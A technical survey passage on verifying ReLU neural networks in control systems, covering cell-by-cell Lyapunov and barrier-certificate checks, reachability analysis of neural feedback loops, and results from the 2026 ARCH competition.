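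V is affine on a single cell, which simplifies both tests. Its lowest value on the cell is at a vertex, so Hyperlyve shows that V is positive by evaluating it at the vertices QHull has already found. The gradient of V is constant on the cell, so only f varies in the second test.

One of the paper's test systems has two state variables, which change at the rates

f1 = −x1 + x1x2 and f2 = −x2.

No polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system over the whole plane. Let us try V = |x1| + |x2|, which a network with four hidden neurons can compute. Its cells are the four quarters of the plane. Where both variables are positive, the gradient is (1, 1) and V changes at the rate

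x1(x2 − 1) − x2.

If neither variable exceeds 1, this is negative everywhere except at the origin. The condition also holds in the other three quarters of the square from −1 to 1, so V is valid there. It fails on a larger square. At (3, 2), for example, the rate is 3 − 2 = 1, so V increases.

A verifier that treats the whole square as one problem has to bound the gradient and the velocity together. On the square from −1 to 1, the first component of the gradient can be −1 or 1, and f1 lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic therefore gives an upper bound of 2 for their product, although the product is never positive. In the quarter where both variables are positive, the component is exactly 1 and f1 is at most 0, so the same arithmetic gives the correct upper bound of 0.

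Most velocities are more complicated than this, so Hyperlyve uses branch and bound within each cell. Standard tools compute a linear bound that holds over a box, then take its maximum over that box. A cell usually has slanted sides and fills only part of the box, so Hyperlyve uses an LP to maximise the bound over the cell itself. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) describes this technique in detail. For one condition in a spacecraft-docking problem, the bound reached +23.1 at a corner of the box, but its maximum over the relevant region was −0.82, which completed the proof without any splitting.

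Every verifier of this kind has to leave out a small neighbourhood of the origin, because the rate is exactly zero at the origin and rounding errors make the test unreliable nearby. Hyperlyve leaves out states whose coordinates are all within 10⁻⁶ of zero. The three other methods for finding Lyapunov functions that Yarbrough and colleagues tested leave out neighbourhoods with radii ranging from about 10⁻⁴ to 0.1.

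### Comparison with branch and bound over the whole domain

Yarbrough and colleagues gave the same Lyapunov functions to α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, the two best programs in the 2026 verification competition. These had a graphics processor and treated each function as a single problem. Hyperlyve used the 64-core processor. The table gives the time in seconds to certify some of the valid functions, again with a limit of one hour:

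| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two-variable system above | 2 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Epidemic model, 5 nodes | 5 | 139.7 | timeout | 3.2 |
| Epidemic models, 7 to 10 nodes | 7–10 | timeout | timeout | 3.2–3.3 |
| TLPRA, a two-link robot arm | 4 | timeout | timeout | 143.2 |

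The Lyapunov networks in the epidemic example have only 24 hidden neurons, and the trained networks had between 46 and 256 cells. The results therefore do not show that cell enumeration works well with ten inputs in general.

On invalid functions, the three programs were usually about equally fast. In seven of ten tests, they found their first counterexamples within half a second of each other, mostly after about two seconds. The large differences appeared late in training, when few violations remained. On a late robot-arm network, Hyperlyve found the only counterexample after 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds, and vibecheck timed out. Hyperlyve's time was somewhat lucky, since checking all the cells took 125 seconds and a single violation would be found about halfway through on average, but even the full 125 seconds is far less than α,β-CROWN took.

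*Fit-LRP* reports single-core times, which help to separate the algorithm from the hardware. It covers a nearly identical robot-arm network with 3,068 cells and an epidemic network with 2,710. The times are in seconds:

| Method | Hardware | Robot arm | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, whole domain | Graphics processor | 27,205 | 25,665 |
| α,β-CROWN, cell by cell | One core | 9,701 | 6,078 |
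| Fit-LRP, cell by cell | One core | 8,253 | 4,178 |
| Fit-LRP, cell by cell | 64 cores | – | 81 |

On the epidemic network, checking the cells separately on 64 cores was 317 times as fast as the graphics processor. The method accounts for a factor of about 6, and using 64 cores instead of one accounts for a factor of about 52. Dividing the problem into cells contributed more to the factor of 6 than the LPs did, since α,β-CROWN was 4.2 times as fast on one core when it worked cell by cell.

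The number of subproblems does not depend on the hardware. For the robot arm, this number fell from 56.5 million over the whole domain to about 304,000 when α,β-CROWN worked cell by cell, and to 135,000 with Fit-LRP. Yarbrough and colleagues attribute the drop to the constant gradient and to the excluded neighbourhood of the origin. A whole-domain search has to handle this neighbourhood as a list of alternative cases, while only some of the cells touch it.

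Hyperlyve's 143 seconds on the robot arm, using 64 cores, amount to at most about 9,200 seconds of processor time, close to the 8,253 seconds that Fit-LRP needed on one core. Although the method made the problem several times smaller, Hyperlyve would probably also have exceeded the one-hour limit on a single core.

Adding cores would eventually stop helping, because a run cannot finish before its slowest cell does. α,β-CROWN needed 103 seconds and more than 36,000 subproblems for one robot-arm cell, where V decreased only very slightly. With Fit-LRP, no cell took longer than 8.9 seconds.

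### Collecting counterexamples for training

Hyperlyve can also train the Lyapunov function V. It trains a candidate on sample states, checks every cell, adds the counterexamples to the training data and repeats until none are left. If V fails to decrease at a counterexample, Hyperlyve moves that counterexample to the worst violation nearby before adding it, which gives a stronger training signal.

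For this purpose, it makes sense to continue after the first violation. On an early candidate for the Lorenz system, all three programs found a counterexample in about two seconds. The other two then stopped, while Hyperlyve checked the remaining cells and found 220 more in the next nine seconds. On an early robot-arm candidate, Hyperlyve found 545 counterexamples in 136 seconds. Each failing cell supplies at least one, so the counterexamples come from every part of the domain where the candidate is wrong. The first version of Hyperlyve, which Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues published in May 2026 for networks with one hidden layer, already collected counterexamples this way but did not use them for training.

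Using more counterexamples per round should reduce the number of training rounds, but Yarbrough and colleagues did not test this by training the same network with only one counterexample per round. They compared the complete training loop with three other methods. Only Hyperlyve produced a certified function for the robot arm, taking 3,194 seconds on average. A program called Fossil was faster on the two smallest epidemic models. The methods train different kinds of networks in different ways, so we cannot tell from these times how much the extra counterexamples helped. The speed of the checks does matter, because α,β-CROWN took almost as long to find one counterexample in the late robot-arm network as Hyperlyve took for the entire loop.

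## Which strategy suits a network that runs in a feedback loop?

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles without following it from one moment to the next. Reachability analysis can follow the system directly. In a feedback loop, a controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action. The action changes the state, which the controller then reads again. If a ReLU network F computes each new state from the previous one, then

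xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ).

The state after T steps is the output of T copies of F joined end to end. If F has N hidden neurons and L layers, the joined network has TN hidden neurons and TL layers.

F has to describe both the controller and the machine it controls. Exact methods therefore need either a machine whose motion is piecewise linear or a ReLU network trained to approximate that motion. If a trained network is used, any proof applies to the learned model rather than the machine itself.

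### Three ways to follow the loop

Take a loop with one state variable x, which starts between −4 and 4, and the network

F(x) = 0.5 ReLU(x + 5) − 2.5 + 1.5 ReLU(x − 1).

The first neuron is always on here, so F has two cells. F equals 0.5x where x ≤ 1 and 2x − 1.5 where x ≥ 1.

We can unroll the loop, which means analysing all T copies of the network as one. Two copies have three cells, with boundaries at x = 1 and at x = 1.25, where 2x − 1.5 = 1 and the second copy's neuron switches. Each further copy adds one cell, so ten copies have 11 cells. In a less orderly loop, the number could double with every copy and reach 1,024.

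We can also use either exact strategy to find the cells of F and their affine maps once, then reuse them at every step. At each step, the program intersects the current set with every cell and applies that cell's affine map to the intersection. However, the set may break up into more and more polyhedra.

The third way is to replace the set after each step with a simpler one that contains it. This limits the work per step, but the errors accumulate. Suppose F rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and the program encloses each result in an upright box. Each box is √2 times as wide as the one before, so after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as it was at the start, even though the true set is back where it started.

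*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls an analysis "concrete" if it goes one step at a time and "symbolic" if it treats several steps together, and names scalability as the main difficulty of the symbolic kind. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) notes that going one step at a time would do no harm if every intermediate set were exact.

### Fifty steps of a pendulum

In their conference paper, Vincent and Schwager unrolled a model of a damped pendulum. The model was a network with one hidden layer of 12 neurons, trained to predict how the pendulum's angle and speed change in 0.1 seconds. Fifty copies chained together cover five seconds and have 600 neurons. For starting angles within 90 degrees of zero and starting speeds up to 90 degrees per second, RPM computed 2,781 cells and the forward reachable set in 87 seconds on the 2013 laptop.

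That is few cells for 600 neurons, since the rule of thumb N^n gives 360,000. The count is probably low because the pendulum loses energy, which brings its possible states closer together and leaves the later copies less and less to split.

Every starting state led back into the starting set after 50 steps. This is slightly weaker than proving that the set is invariant, which would mean that a state inside it never leaves. A state could still leave and return within the 50 steps.

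Vincent and Schwager also computed a backward reachable set, the states from which the pendulum ends with its angle within 5 degrees and its angular velocity within 2 degrees per second of zero. All of these states had positive starting angles. A real pendulum behaves the same way on both sides, so the result showed a fault in the learned model.

The same paper suggests that layer-by-layer methods may become intractable in a feedback loop, but it does not test one on the pendulum. Unrolling gives both strategies the same cells and the same upper limit on tests, so these counts give RPM no advantage.

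Disturbances are a greater problem for both strategies. If an unknown gust of wind adds one input at each step, the 50-step pendulum network has 52 inputs instead of two. The number of inputs is the exponent in the rule of thumb, so exact unrolling soon becomes impractical.

### Growing a region of attraction

A region of attraction is a set of states from which the system converges to a stable fixed point. A fixed point is a state that F leaves unchanged. To find one on a cell where F(x) = Cx + d, Vincent and Schwager solve

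(I − C)x = d

and check that the solution lies inside the cell. The fixed point is stable if all the eigenvalues of C have magnitude less than 1, so that small deviations die out. The one-variable loop has a stable fixed point at 0, where the slope is 0.5, and an unstable one at 1.5, where the slope is 2.

The method starts with a small invariant polytope around the stable fixed point, inside that point's cell, and computes the states that lead into it. For the one-variable loop, we can start with the interval from −0.5 to 0.5:

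| Steps back | Region of attraction |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | −2 to 1.25 |
| 3 | −4 to 1.375 |

At each step, the upper end moves half the remaining distance to 1.5 but never reaches it. This is correct because states above 1.5 move away. Every state in the first interval leads to another state in that interval, so each region contains the one before.

### Skipping cells when the preimage is connected

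A search for a backward reachable set, or preimage, normally has to process every cell in the domain, because the preimage may have several separate pieces. For example, the preimage of [0.5, 1] under the map |x| consists of [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], and a search that stayed close to one interval would miss the other.

This cannot happen if the map is a homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse), because the preimage of a connected set is then connected. RPM can start in a cell that contains part of the preimage and add only neighbours that also contain part of it, which it can do easily by crossing facets. Layer-by-layer propagation does not track which cells are neighbours, so it would need some other way to discard branches, such as bounds that show a branch cannot reach the target.

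Vincent and Schwager use determinants to test for a homeomorphism. For two state variables, the top-left entry of C and the determinant of C must each be nonzero and have the same sign on every cell. With more variables, the same condition applies to the determinant of every square block in the top-left corner of C. The one-variable loop passes because both its slopes are positive.

They used this shortcut on a network that models the van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system, run backwards in time so that its closed orbit encloses a region of attraction. The network has 248 cells and two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and each step covers 0.1 seconds. Ten copies joined end to end have 33,946 cells. Homeomorphisms joined this way form another homeomorphism, so testing the 248 cells of one copy was enough to show that the ten-copy network is a homeomorphism. RPM then had to process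 only 2,735 cells and took 1 minute instead of 16.

Vincent and Schwager were surprised to find the property in many of their learned models, none of which they had trained to have it. This is perhaps less surprising for models of physical motion, because the equations of motion can usually be solved backwards in time.

If a program used the shortcut on a map that is not a homeomorphism, it could miss part of the set it was computing. A region of attraction would still be valid, only smaller, but in a search for unsafe inputs the program could overlook a counterexample and wrongly certify the system as safe.

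### Reusing the cells of a taxiing aircraft

The largest example is TaxiNet, a system that steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a camera on its wing. One network approximates the image for a given position and heading, a second computes the rudder angle, and a third predicts the state 0.2 seconds later. Joined together, they form a ReLU network whose two inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line (up to 5 metres) and its heading error (up to 15 degrees).

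RPM took 44 hours to find the network's 93,298 cells, or about 1.7 seconds per cell. Much of that time is probably due to the implementation. On a TaxiNet network with 280,217 cells, the Hyperlyve program by Yarbrough and colleagues used less than 0.02 seconds of processor time per cell, although the two networks may differ in size.

Vincent and Schwager reused the one-step cells instead of unrolling this loop. They searched only the connected preimages and merged polyhedra after each step to keep their number down. The system has two stable fixed points and an unstable one. After 51 steps (about ten seconds), the regions of attraction around the two stable points consisted of 13,805 polyhedra. Earlier methods for finding such regions in piecewise-affine systems had handled only about a thousand cells.

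A network with few cells can still take a long time to analyze. A learned model of a pendulum with a motor has only 217 cells over angle, speed and torque. Vincent and Schwager used MPT3, a MATLAB toolbox, to find its control invariant set, the states from which some choice of torques can keep the pendulum in the set forever. MPT3 starts with the whole domain and repeatedly removes states from which no allowed torque leads to one of the remaining states. This took 61 steps and 10 hours, and produced a set of 958 polyhedra in three separate pieces.

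Nearly all of those 10 hours must have gone into set operations, since finding 217 cells of a small network takes seconds. Unlike the computation of a growing region of attraction, this one does not give a valid result if stopped early. While the set is still shrinking, it contains states that the motor cannot keep inside it, so it is not yet control invariant.

### Checking only the cells on a boundary

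A barrier certificate proves safety for all future time without computing the system's states step by step. It is a function h that is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. If the set where h ≥ 0 is also invariant, the system never leaves it and so never reaches an unsafe state.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, check certificates that are ReLU networks. The system itself can be nonlinear and moves with velocity f(x). On each cell, h(x) = w·x + b, so h changes at the rate w·f(x). The set is invariant exactly when

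w·f(x) ≥ 0

wherever h is zero. Only cells that contain part of this boundary matter, apart from cells that it merely touches at a corner or edge.

For example, the system from the previous section has velocities f1 = −x1 + x1x2 and f2 = −x2. Take h = 1 − |x1| − |x2|, whose boundary is a diamond. On the edge where both variables are positive, w is (−1, −1) and h changes at the rate x1(1 − x2) + x2, which is positive everywhere on that edge. The rate is also positive on the other three edges, so no state can leave the diamond.

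The program finds the boundary cells as follows:

1. It picks one point where h is positive and one where h is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them, always keeping the half on which h changes sign.
2. When the segment is very short, interval arithmetic settles the states of most neurons. The program tries the remaining combinations until it finds a cell that the boundary passes through.
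3. It removes the cell's redundant half-spaces and uses an LP for each facet to check whether the boundary meets it.
4. Where the boundary does, it tests the cells that meet at the point the LP returns, and adds those that contain part of the boundary. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds no new cells.

The saving can be large. In two dimensions, 128 lines can create up to 8,257 cells, but a closed curve that crosses each line twice passes through at most 256 of them.

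The proof that the search finds every boundary cell assumes that the boundary is connected. If the set where h ≥ 0 consists of disconnected pieces, Ren and colleagues point out that it is enough to check the piece containing the starting states. A ring-shaped set is a more serious problem because its boundary has separate inner and outer parts. A search that follows only the outer part would not detect a system leaving the ring through the hole.

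Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates for four systems:

| System | State variables | Verified | Disproved | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4–774 |
| Complex | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5–19,686 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8–22,571 |
| Decay | 6 | 2 | 2 | 348–31,113 |

Ren and colleagues compared their method with one that Hongchao Zhang and colleagues published in 2023. The 2023 method also checks every combination of boundary cells that meet, and n cells that meet at one point have 2^n − 1 combinations. It verified five of the Arch3 certificates and none of the others, and it ran out of memory on several. Ren and colleagues' method was faster in every case that both completed except one, where it took 205 seconds and the 2023 method took 198.

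The times still rise steeply with the number of state variables. The slowest certificate for the six-variable system took more than eight hours, although it has only 24 hidden neurons. These times include checking the inequality on each cell, so they do not show how long the enumeration alone took.

### How propagation tools handle the loop

A propagation tool must track how the control depends on the state. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller chooses u = −0.5x, so that x halves at every step. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges gives a next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps of this, the computed range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

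Star sets avoid this error because the state and the control share the same coefficients α. If x = c + Gα and u = e + Hα, and the machine follows the linear rule Ax + Bu, then the next state is

(Ac + Be) + (AG + BH)α.

In the example, x = α and u = −0.5α, so the next state is exactly 0.5α. NNV, the program by Tran and colleagues, uses this calculation to find the reachable states exactly when the machine is linear and time advances in fixed steps. For nonlinear machines, it over-approximates them.

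Tran and colleagues tested NNV on a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car in front brakes hard, and the controller has to keep a safe distance for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. With a linear model of the cars, NNV took 9.6 seconds to certify the controller as safe when the front car starts at 29 to 30 metres per second. The controller had been trained on that linear model, and when they added a small friction term that made the model nonlinear, it was unsafe in every case they tried. Similarly, RPM's proofs about learned models may not hold for the real machines.

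Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) applied propagation tools to the taxiing aircraft in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. Their image generator has extra inputs for changes in the surroundings, so one state can produce many images. An earlier method divided the states into a grid of rectangles, bounded the rudder angle for each rectangle, and expanded the next set of states to fill whole rectangles. This lost the link between state and control within each step and added rounding error between steps.

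Cai and colleagues reduced the first error by analysing the image generator, controller and aircraft motion together. They reduced the second by unrolling several steps at a time and passing them to nnenum or α,β-CROWN. The earlier method's final reachable set was 175 per cent larger than theirs. They also analysed an emergency braking system with convolutional and transformer layers. Its generated images have 24 times as many values, and the earlier method could not prove any of its states safe.

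*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), which uses NNV's tools, reports that unrolling more steps gives tighter sets but takes more computation. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes exact sets with hybrid zonotopes, the compact format with two kinds of coefficients. The description of these sets grows with the total number of neurons that can switch across all steps. When that number exceeds a chosen limit, the method limits the description's size by replacing some of the exact ReLUs with a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph, so the sets are no longer exact.

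### Results from the 2026 ARCH competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying systems that change continuously over time, has a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for four programs and 12 benchmarks. All four programs pass over-approximations through the controller instead of enumerating cells. They combine these with separate methods for the machine's motion, often polynomial approximations with error bounds.

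Most benchmarks have several variants. The table counts the variants that three of the programs attempted:

| Program | Attempted | Verified | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The fourth program, immrax, attempted six variants. It models the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which can change the answer. The competition does not rank the programs.

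These programs can analyze systems that exact enumeration cannot handle. One is a quadrotor with 12 state variables, whose controller uses smooth activation functions and so has no cells to enumerate. The quadrotor has to climb to a target height and stay there, and each component of its position and velocity can start anywhere within 0.4 of zero. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only when each starting range was a hundredth as wide.

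Accumulated error still prevents the programs from verifying some benchmarks. In one, a cart balances a pole and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. Only CORA verified it, with every starting range shrunk to 40 per cent of its width. No program solved the full version of a spacecraft-docking benchmark, whose speed limit depends on the distance to the target. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's reachable set kept growing until it was useless.

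The way a controller is trained can make a feedback loop much easier to verify. In a navigation benchmark where a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained on individual states and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of states.
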